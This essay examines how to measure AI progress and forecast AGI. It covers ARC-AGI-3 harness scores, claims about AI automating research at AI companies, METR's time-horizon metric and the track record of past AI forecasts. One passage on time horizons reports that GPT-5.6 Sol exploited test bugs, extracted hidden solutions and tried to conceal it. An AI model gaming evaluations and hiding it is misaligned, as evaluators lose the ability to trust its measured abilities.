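Enthusiasts complain that sceptics name a task as proof of intelligence, then dismiss the task once a machine can do it. The computer scientist Larry Tesler made the same complaint around 1970, when he defined intelligence as whatever machines haven't done yet.

Sceptics sometimes have good reason to change their minds about a test. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that by 2018 language models were beating people on a reading comprehension benchmark, yet were useless for most tasks. A person who passes such a test can usually also read a contract or follow a recipe. The models had learned to pass it without those abilities, so their scores were weaker evidence of broader ability than a person's would be.

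A sceptic who says the test was flawed every time a machine passes one should become less confident each time. If she names ten tests and machines pass all ten, she may be right that each was flawed, but she has still been wrong ten times about what would be hard for machines. It is fair to criticise a sceptic whose estimate never changes. She can guard against this criticism by writing down beforehand which results would change her mind, and by how much.

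Enthusiasts also change the criteria, usually to make them easier to meet. In the summer of 2026 Elon Musk and then Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, declared that the singularity had arrived, according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* The word usually refers to technological change so fast that people can no longer follow or control it. Gary Marcus replied that none of the executives making such claims had defined what they meant. Nick Bostrom thought it might be impossible to know when the moment had come, just as someone falling into a large black hole notices nothing on crossing the point of no return. If he is right, there may never be a demonstration, and historians may have to agree on a date later.

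### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI is a series of tests designed to avoid the problem with chess. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued in 2019 that a system's skill at a task is little evidence of its intelligence, because its builders can produce that skill with enough data or practice. He proposed measuring how efficiently the system learns something new. The first version of his test consisted of puzzles made of coloured grids, whose rule the solver has to work out from a few examples. By 2026 the best models were solving about 98% of them.

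ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, uses small interactive games instead. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the controls and the goal, then reach the goal on levels that get harder. People can finish every game, but the best AI model at release scored 0.5%.

The score depends on how many actions a system takes compared with people. The rule the foundation published at the release squares this ratio, so a system that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline gets a quarter of the marks for that level. A total of 62.7% could come from a system that finished every level with about 26% more actions than people, or from one that matched people on some levels and failed the rest.

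On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the foundation published two scores for it in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Astra got 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the program that passes a model each new screen, carries out the move the model chooses, and controls how much of the game so far the model can see. A long game produces more history than a model can easily use. If the harness drops the wrong part, the model may lose the record of what a button does and waste actions finding out again.

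Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, which treats every company's models alike. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which let it use features that OpenAI had designed for managing this history. The foundation regards 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models' scores.

OpenAI claimed that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3". The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. The Next Web went further in a headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026). The harness explains the last 37 points but not the other 62.7, and less than six months earlier the best model had scored 0.5%.

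Which score matters depends on the question. Choosing between models requires testing them under the same conditions. The whole system's score is the relevant one for whether any AI system can learn unfamiliar games about as efficiently as people, and it shows that one can on these games. Neither score shows whether OpenAI's memory features would help as much on tasks that look nothing like the games. DeepMind faced a similar question after AlphaGo and answered it by trying its method on other games.

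In December 2024, long before this result, Chollet said that AGI would have arrived when nobody could any longer design tasks that were easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. By that standard, no score on a single test can demonstrate AGI, so the foundation's caution was consistent with what he had already said. However, the standard never gives a definite date, because people may fail to find such a task for a year and then find one.

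A mathematical proof that a computer can check leaves less to argue about. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) reports that a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, and that others have since verified it. The hypothesis was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Sceptics can accept the proof without trusting the company, though they can still ask how much of the work was Claude's and how much the mathematician's.

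### Four claims about AI research

The same question arises in the most consequential dispute of 2026, over automated AI research, meaning AI systems that do the work of developing better AI systems with little or no human help. People often run together four claims:

1. AI writes most of the code at AI companies.
2. AI leads research projects.
3. AI speeds up the progress of AI.
4. The speed-up sustains itself, so that each improvement brings the next one sooner without more people or computers.

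Each of these could be true while the next is false. Most of the evidence comes from the companies, which want to impress investors but may also want to avoid alarming regulators, so it isn't obvious which way their interests distort the figures.

### Writing the code

In its June 2026 report *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic said its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The amount had been steady from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. Anthropic acknowledged that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

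Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out what eight times as much code means for research. He concluded that under every standard economic model he considered, coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. A common formula shows how such an argument works:

research output = code<sup>a</sup> × other work<sup>1−a</sup>

Here *a* is the importance of coding to the research. If the amount of code rises eightfold and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of 8<sup>a</sup>, which is 1.5 if *a* is a fifth, 2 if it is a third, and 2.8 if it is a half. Kwa also assumed that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, which Anthropic's caveat makes doubtful. He noted that some of his colleagues disagreed, and that Claude had checked the mathematics but no other person had.

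Anthropic's staff give much higher figures. In informal polls in October 2026, users of its most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* This was twice what they had reported a few months earlier with a previous model. For the newer figure to be literally true, a job that used to take twelve hours, including meetings and waiting for experiments, would have to take one. If AI did half of somebody's work instantly and left the other half unchanged, she would be only twice as productive.

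Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* applies a similar test to an earlier claim of a fourfold productivity gain. The test is whether Anthropic would be equally happy if its technical staff had no AI but could each do four hours' work in every hour, and the author thought this very unlikely.

In METR's 2025 trial, programmers wrongly believed that AI tools had made them faster, which is a good reason to distrust such impressions. According to the abstract, reprinted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, economics experts had predicted that the tools would cut the time by 39%, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%. However, the trial included only 16 programmers.

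METR (2026) made a related criticism in its May review of Anthropic's February risk report. It found that the company's staff survey was too small, and its questions too coarse, to provide much evidence about the level of risk.

### Leading projects

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads", meaning that Claude directs the work under human supervision. The share was under 1% in February and 26% in August. Anthropic noted that its own models made the ratings. A model might give other models too much credit, and outsiders cannot check the underlying work.

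People have already begun to extrapolate the index. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes Benjamin Todd's estimate that Claude will lead the company's research by the middle of 2027. But two measurements are consistent with very different forecasts. A straight line through the February and August figures reaches about 51% in February 2027, while an S-shaped curve reaches about 92%.

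OpenAI said on 6 September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set priorities and direct the work. OpenAI made the measurements itself, and Altman had publicly promised such an intern by September. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed a person to intervene.

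Outsiders, who have less reason to favour the result, have run smaller tests. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two papers that had not yet appeared, so the agents could not have seen the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers judged both results and rejected them. Repeating one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced much the same outcome. Two papers are a tiny sample, and researchers may be hard on an approach that differs from their own, but the test did measure research as well as programming.

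The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's attempt to compare the costs of AI and human research. METR used a public contest to see who could train a small language model fastest. Volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two in 82 steps. Interviews with two of them suggested that a 1% improvement took about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 a run to improve on an already very fast version. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, gained about 1% and 1.5%. METR estimated that each model was better value than people only below a certain budget, which ranged from $0 to $3,300 depending on the model.

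The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the models' ideas were usable in principle, though many were not very original. METR considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain, and it may be too high or too low by enough to change the comparison. Still, the result suggests that in this contest the models were good at small improvements and poor at large ones.

### Time horizons and their ceiling

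METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, tracks how long a task an AI system can finish by itself. METR first records how long skilled people take to do each task in a set, most of them in software. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results, in which the chance of success falls as the tasks get longer:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)<sup>k</sup>)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *k* is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon, the value of *t* at which that chance is 50%. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in late 2024, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Williams, citing METR's update of 20 November 2026, reports that the horizon has doubled about every seven months since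 2019, but every three or four months since 2024.

To find the point where a model fails half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and it now has too few of them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, so the result on any one of them can change the estimate a lot. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours.

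GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in METR's tests, extracted hidden solutions and tried to conceal what it had done. Its estimated time horizon was either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted those runs, and METR considered neither figure reliable.

Critics also question what the horizon means below the ceiling. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that success half the time is a low standard. If k is 1 in the formula, a model with a 12-hour horizon at 50% success has a horizon of only 3 hours at 80% and 38 minutes at 95%. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR took its human times from a small, unrepresentative group. METR itself had listed several ways in which its tasks differ from real ones, including that a computer can score them and that they don't involve working with anyone else.

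In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the futurist Ramez Naam compares the forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that the models manage far shorter tasks in real work than on METR's tests, and that the gap between forecast and reality is growing. This is a serious objection, but the internal data cover the jobs that staff chose to hand over. Staff may hand over harder jobs as models improve, which would make progress look slower.

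More than twenty researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, wrote in a September 2026 paper that, on some tentative extrapolations, AI will automate months-long research projects by the middle of 2028, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame. A simple calculation gives similar dates. Three months of work is about 500 hours, which is five doublings from the 16-hour horizon of spring 2026. AI would reach that level around the end of 2027 if the horizon doubles every four months, and in early 2029 if it doubles every seven. But these dates are for succeeding half the time on tidy tasks, and the case studies by Kirgis and colleagues suggest that research needs more than that.

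### Speeding up progress

The best evidence that AI is speeding up AI progress appeared on 5 November 2026. METR staff had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models, and had interviewed about 15 people. They concluded that by October 2026 the company was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

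The estimate relies heavily on Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the reason. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its earlier pace without AI.

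Two months earlier, Anthropic had reported that it had not found a sustained doubling of its pace. This conflicts with METR's finding less than it seems to. The company's Haiku 5.5 model card had given a speed-up of 1.7, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. thezvi acknowledges that someone who looked only at public models could see one jump, at Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged rate. Marcus similarly thought Mythos was not far off the earlier trend on Epoch's broader index.

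Whether researchers detect a change of pace also depends on their method. Epoch AI compared eight curves, from a straight line to more complex shapes, and used several ways of deciding which models to count, partly because a company that releases models more often can look as if it is improving faster.

METR said it might have overestimated because the index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, factors other than AI may have helped, and Anthropic's progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. It might also have underestimated, because some growth rates had risen recently and automation was still spreading. METR's staff disagreed about how to interpret the evidence. According to thezvi, they had not expected to find a substantial acceleration.

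The public cannot check the most important evidence. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of what METR considered most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removals in a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised an analysis by Anthropic.

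Readers are therefore in much the same position as people before 1908 who had only the Wrights' letters to go on, except that an outside group, METR, has seen the AI system. METR is somewhat independent of Anthropic. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free access to their models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Anthropic's interests are mixed. It was about to sell shares to the public, and a report of fast progress might attract buyers, but its chief executive was also asking the industry to slow down.

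It seems more likely than not that AI speeds up progress at Anthropic, at least on tasks that are easy to check. The size of the effect is much less certain. No outsider has yet examined another company as closely.

### Does the speed-up sustain itself?

Even if AI doubles the pace of AI research, the pace won't necessarily keep accelerating. In July 2026 METR published a note by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham on a new economic model of whether the feedback from AI to AI research could be strong enough to sustain acceleration without outside help. Models of this kind compare how fast the research needed for each improvement grows with how fast the amount of research being done grows. As a field advances, the next improvement usually takes more research than the last, but if AI does the research, each improvement also increases the amount that gets done.

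Suppose each improvement takes twice as much research as the one before, the first takes 12 months, and the number of people and computers stays the same. The table shows how many months the next improvements take.

| Increase in research output from each improvement | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 12 | 16 | 21 | 28 |
| 2 times | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2.5 times | 12 | 9.6 | 7.7 | 6.1 |

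In the top row, AI helps a great deal, but progress still slows down. In the bottom row, each improvement takes less time than the last. If that continued forever, an unlimited number of improvements would fit into 60 months, so something would have to run out first. A company in the top row could also see its pace double for a while if it quickly adopted AI across its work or bought many more computers.

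Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, accepts that AI is already helping to improve AI, but estimates that the feedback would have to be five to ten times as strong as it is now to sustain itself. In the table's terms, this could mean that each improvement raises research output by only 7% to 15%, when it would need to double that output. His reasons include sharply diminishing returns and the growing resources that companies need just to keep up the present pace. He still expects very fast progress, and allows that he could be the next forecaster to underestimate AI.

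Naam wrote in September that he saw no sign of acceleration. METR's November findings count against that, at least for one company, but not directly against his estimate of the feedback. METR also reported no evidence of a major bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data over the next 12 months, which is harder for him to explain. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and it was not confident in the conclusion. thezvi is much less cautious and writes that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. That extrapolation assumes the bottom row of the table, which is the point in dispute.

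Williams, who describes himself as broadly sympathetic to the sceptics, thinks their best arguments concern speed and scale. In his view, these arguments may show that self-improvement will be slower, or its results less even, than enthusiasts expect, but they don't show that AI is heading in a different direction, and none is conclusive. If he is right, the best sceptics have largely stopped disputing whether AI can contribute to AI research and now dispute how much it contributes. That is probably a fair description of the debate over the two claims about code and projects, but Marcus and Witkin still doubt that the usual measures show much about general ability.

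### What would settle each claim

The claim that AI writes most of the code needs little more evidence, since outside auditors could confirm it from a company's records. A company could measure what the code is worth by choosing teams at random to work without AI for a month, then comparing what they finished with what the other teams finished. METR did this with individual tasks in its 2025 trial. A trial with whole teams would also count the time people spend reviewing the models' work.

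Researchers could settle whether AI leads projects by repeating the Kirgis study with a hundred unpublished questions instead of two. Reviewers would judge papers by people and papers by agents without knowing which were which. If they accepted both kinds at about the same rate, and nobody had helped the agents choose a direction, it would be hard to deny that AI could lead research. If they rejected nearly all the agents' papers, that would be strong evidence that the companies mean something less than this by "leading". METR's cost comparison would provide another check if models began to beat people on budgets of hundreds of thousands of dollars.

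A sustained speed-up should become visible outside the companies, because unreleased models eventually come out. If Anthropic has really doubled its pace, its public models should rise above the old trend during 2027, including on private tests that outsiders wrote beforehand and on tasks that a computer can't score. METR's Cunningham and Nate Rush have also examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms, which a company can't easily tailor in its own favor. If the released models stay on the old trend, the 1.9 was probably a product of the index or of the slow preceding years.

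Self-sustaining progress is the hardest to test, because companies keep adding computers and staff. The clearest evidence would be improvements arriving at shorter and shorter intervals while a company's computing power stayed flat, perhaps because of a chip shortage. Progress that slowed as soon as the company stopped adding computers would support Naam. Several intervals would have to pass before anyone could be sure they were shrinking, so the evidence would come only after progress had been accelerating for some time.

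## How far past forecasts and precedent support a prediction

Anyone who wants a date for AGI before that evidence arrives has to rely on forecasts. Researchers have been making them since the 1950s, so many can now be checked. Some predicted dates that were decades too early, while others, mostly recent forecasts about test scores, predicted dates that were years too late.

### Predictions that were too early

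In 1957 Herbert Simon gave a talk, written with Allen Newell, that predicted four achievements within ten years. Both men were founders of AI research. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes all four from the version they published in 1958.

| Prediction for 1967 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A computer will be the world chess champion | Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, thirty years late |
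| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | A program proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra from the 1930s, in 1996 |
| Critics will accept a computer's music as having considerable aesthetic value | Hard to date, because critics disagree about what counts |
| Most theories in psychology will be computer programs or qualitative statements | Hard to judge, because "qualitative statements" covers so much |

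Simon and Newell gave no probabilities, so we can't tell how confident they were. In 1998 the philosopher William Rapaport asked Simon for the source of the chess prediction. Simon replied that the predictions were "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and that he would make them again (Rapaport and Simon 1998, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*). His assessment is defensible if he meant what machines would eventually do, but not if he meant when they would do it.

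Simon also predicted that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People often date this prediction to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the originals of many early forecasts, dates it to 1960 and thinks people commonly exaggerate its boldness. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep an economic advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face, so he was not predicting that machines would take every job. He was still wrong about what machines could do, since no machine in 1980 came close to doing all the work a person can do.

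The mathematician I. J. Good stated the uncertainty in his forecasts. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or between 13 and 30 years, provided that someone built one within a century. In 1970 he expected a machine cleverer than any person in about 1994, give or take ten years. His central estimate had moved from 1979 to 1994.

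Early enthusiasts had plenty of critics. At a 1961 panel discussion, Marvin Minsky bet that a computer would one day read handwriting faster than a person, and John Pierce of Bell Labs asked, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?" Some reports of the enthusiasm may also be inaccurate. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article made at least one factual error, getting Alan Turing's first name wrong.

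A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field gives a better idea of ordinary opinion. Of these, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. The first group was wrong by 1992 and, by most definitions of AGI, the second was wrong by 2022. Most respondents expected this to take more than 20 years, but more than half were still too early.

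### Ninety-five predictions and a misread column

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, studied 95 predictions that gave a date for human-level AI. The dates often differed by fifty years, even among experts. Of the 62 predictions they labelled as expert, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no better than anyone else at predicting when AI would arrive.

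Armstrong and Sotala's comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* points out that their spreadsheet has no column for expertise. They apparently used a column that records how each person arrived at a prediction, with "expert authority" as one of the options, so Ray Kurzweil and four others appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction. When Armstrong sorted the predictions by the kind of person who made them, people working specifically on AGI were optimistic, much like futurists, while those outside AI and futurism were pessimistic.

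After the correction, predictions still clustered 10 to 25 years ahead in every group except the outsiders. One popular explanation is that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Armstrong and Sotala tested this on 55 predictions, and only 12 fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. Another explanation is that a twenty-year forecast makes the work sound relevant but can't embarrass anyone soon. The earlier example of the twenty-sided die gives a third explanation, in which the forecasters make no mistake.

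The 95 predictions also come from a narrower range of people than their number suggests. According to Muehlhauser, about 70% came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, and people whom one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. AI Impacts thinks published dates are probably too early, because optimists are more likely to become AI experts and optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. This is a reason to adjust the dates somewhat later, but it doesn't show by how much.

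Armstrong and Sotala give two reasons, independent of the spreadsheet, to expect poor AGI forecasts. First, people learn to forecast well when they soon find out whether they were right, as weather forecasters do, and someone who predicts AGI in twenty years doesn't get that quick feedback. Second, people are fairly good at estimating how long a known kind of work will take, such as making a video game, but bad at predicting when somebody will have a new idea. Arguments that AGI will arrive when computers reach a certain speed assume that no new ideas are needed, and few of the people who made such arguments had shown this.

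### Forecasts that were too late

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at Berkeley, ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted scores on four benchmarks. One was MATH, his group's set of problems from school mathematics competitions. *AI forecasting one year in* reports that the best system scored 6.9% on MATH when the contest began. The forecasters expected 12.7% by the end of June 2022, but the actual score was 50.3%. They had given almost no probability to a score that high.

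The 50.3% score on MATH came out on the day the forecasts fell due, so a deadline one day earlier would have made them look much better. The contest's software also limited how much uncertainty a forecaster could express. But Samotsvety, another group Steinhardt had paid for a forecast, had no such limit and still gave only about a one in four chance of a score above 50.3% by 2026. Steinhardt himself had thought the contest forecasts too bold, and someone had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do.

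The forecasters also underestimated the result on MMLU, the multiple-choice test of academic subjects, predicting 57% when it was about 68%. They slightly overestimated the result on a test that uses images altered to fool the program. In Steinhardt's contest, AI therefore became more capable faster than expected, but it did not become harder to fool faster than expected.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament had 169 participants, including specialists and "superforecasters", people who had forecast unusually well in earlier contests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened in AI.

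| What happened | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Multiplying the probabilities in each column gives the probability that a group would have assigned to all four results if they were independent. The specialists' figure is about 65 times the superforecasters'. This ratio overstates the evidence that specialists understood AI better, because the results were not independent. Progress in language models contributed to all four, so together they may provide little more evidence than one surprising result would.

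The tournament also covered other subjects, and across the 38 questions that had come due, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green technology, so they did not underestimate technology in general. For example, machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the specialists 0.60 million.

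Individual forecasters in either group also failed to beat a formula that extended the current trend or one that assumed nothing would change, partly because many of the questions were about rare events or slow trends. Accuracy on these questions was almost unrelated to beliefs about the risk of human extinction by 2100, so we can't yet use short-term accuracy to decide whose long-term forecasts to trust.

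The early failed forecasts were mostly about general intelligence or when it would arrive, while the recent ones were about scores on particular tests. One person could easily make both mistakes by overestimating how hard a test is for machines and assuming that passing it requires something close to general intelligence, as some people once assumed about chess. The MATH result is good evidence that forecasters underestimate progress on tests, but weaker evidence that they expect AGI too late.

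### How the question changes the answer

In 2016 Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave an even chance within 45 years. When they asked other researchers the same question about occupations instead of tasks, the figure was 122 years. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The second date should therefore be no later than the first, but it was 77 years later.

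Sarma and colleagues attribute such gaps to the fact that full automation also requires companies to adopt the machines. But the survey told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. Respondents also considered particular jobs before answering the question about occupations, which may have reminded them of difficulties they didn't think of when asked about "every task". Whatever the cause, many of these researchers can't have had a settled date in mind.

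The answers are also unstable over time. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for AI to be able to do every task moved 13 years earlier, and the date for every occupation moved 48 years earlier. Sarma and colleagues write that rewording a question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

Forecasts made in 2026 are just as far apart. In June, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* that its panel of experts gave an 80% chance that most of them would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. Metaculus, which combines forecasts from anyone who wants to take part, listed much earlier dates in July.

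| Forecast | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Machines do every task better than people | 2047 |
| Institute's experts, 2026 | AI beats a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
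| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation | 2116 |

The Institute's median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century. Given an 80% chance that it does, the chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 40%, so the experts' overall median must be some years later. Metaculus uses a less demanding definition, since a system can qualify by passing a fixed set of tests. Its forecasters also choose to take part, and people who think AGI is close may be more likely to do so.

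According to Sarma and colleagues, surveys, forecasting sites and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. They consider the direction robust but the dates unreliable, because so few AGI forecasts have come due. In the Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and specialists gave 9%.

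### What studies of technology forecasts found

If we can't judge how reliable AI forecasts are from the forecasts themselves, we might learn something from forecasts of other technologies. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reports that a panel judged fewer than half of these forecasts good and timely, although about 80% of those in computing and communications were correct.

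*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) compared nine features of forecasts and found that only two, the method and the time horizon, made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Forecasts were as likely to be too late as too early. Those about computers and robots were again more accurate than the rest, and nothing in the data explained why. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) found that forecasts made in the 1990s for 2020 had "respectably high" accuracy.

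Muehlhauser thinks we can learn very little from these results, though they sound encouraging. He explains in Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that many old forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but nobody can say when weather forecasts became reliable. Few forecasters gave probabilities. Some predictions were easy, so a high score might mean only that the forecaster had avoided hard questions.

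Even a precise forecast can be hard to score fairly. Muehlhauser commissioned a study modelled on the one by Fye and colleagues. One forecast it assessed, made in 1978, was that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would have jobs in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, which most people would call close. But the study scored the forecast as wrong because it treated it as a prediction of when employment would first reach 55.2%, which happened about five years before 1990.

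The best-designed research is Philip Tetlock's, which asked experts for probabilities on questions with fixed answers, mainly about politics and economics. Muehlhauser found a small decline in accuracy on longer-term questions in this data, although people often cite Tetlock for the claim that expert accuracy falls to the level of chance after five years. The experts' probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by about 15 percentage points on average for short-term questions and about 16 for long-term ones. The probabilities explained about 16% of the variation in short-term outcomes and 13% in long-term ones. But "long-term" usually meant three to five years, which is short compared with the period most AGI forecasts cover.

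### Sudden jumps

Forecasts that extend a trend fail badly when progress jumps. AI Impacts has looked for such jumps in the history of technology, measuring each by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. It lists ten events that clearly amounted to more than a century of progress on at least one measure. Large jumps do happen, then, but we can't estimate how often from this list, because the search began with cases that people had suggested as likely jumps.

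Nuclear weapons are an extreme case of sudden technological progress. Grace (2015) reports in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that nobody in 1940 had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT. By 1945 the best was 4,500 times as effective as TNT, and by 1960 about 5 million times. She attributes the jump to the move from chemical to nuclear energy, because the two differ enormously in scale and no source in between was available. She knows of no obvious equivalent in AI.

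Grace distinguishes this jump from the threshold at which a nuclear pile starts a chain reaction, though people sometimes confuse the two. Yudkowsky and others compare that threshold to the point at which an AI becomes able to improve itself. Even if that comparison is sound, the sudden improvement in explosives between 1940 and 1945 does not make a sudden improvement in AI more likely.

### Turning years of failure into a probability

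About seventy years of failing to build AGI is also a precedent, and a simple formula turns it into a probability. The formula treats each year since 1956, when AI researchers held their founding workshop at Dartmouth College, as one trial. If the chance of success in the first year was 1/k, then after m failures the chance for the following year is 1/(k + m). The chance falls because each failure suggests that the task is harder.

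After m failures, the chance of failing again next year is 1 − 1/(k + m), which equals (k + m − 1)/(k + m). The chance of failing the year after that is (k + m)/(k + m + 1). When we multiply these fractions, the top of each one cancels the bottom of the one before. The chance of failing for n more years is therefore

(k + m − 1) ÷ (k + m + n − 1)

and subtracting this from 1 gives

chance of success within n years = n ÷ (k + m + n − 1)

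With m = 70 and n = 10, a k of 300 gives 10 ÷ 379, or 2.6%, and a k of 2 gives 10 ÷ 81, or 12.3%. The table also shows the prediction each value of k would have given in 1956.

| k | Chance in the first ten years, from 1956 | Chance in the next ten years, after 70 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91% | 12.3% |
| 30 | 26% | 9.2% |
| 100 | 9.2% | 5.6% |
| 300 | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 0.9% |

A k of 2 is hard to defend, because it means a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% within ten. With a k of 300, the cumulative chance reaches 50% only after 299 years. In 1956, the chance of AGI within the next ten years was 28 times as high with a k of 2 as with a k of 300. After seventy years without AGI, it is less than five times as high. The formula now can't give more than 10 ÷ 80, or 12.5%, for the next ten years, however optimistic the starting assumption.

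That ceiling comes from counting every year equally, but far more people work on AI now than in 1956, and their computers are far faster. Suppose we count units of effort instead of years, and that effort has doubled every ten years. Each decade then contains about as much effort as all the earlier ones combined, so if the total so far is 70 units, the next decade adds another 70. If k is still 300 but now applies to units of effort, the chance for the next decade is 70 ÷ (300 + 70 + 70 − 1), or about 16%, instead of 2.6%.

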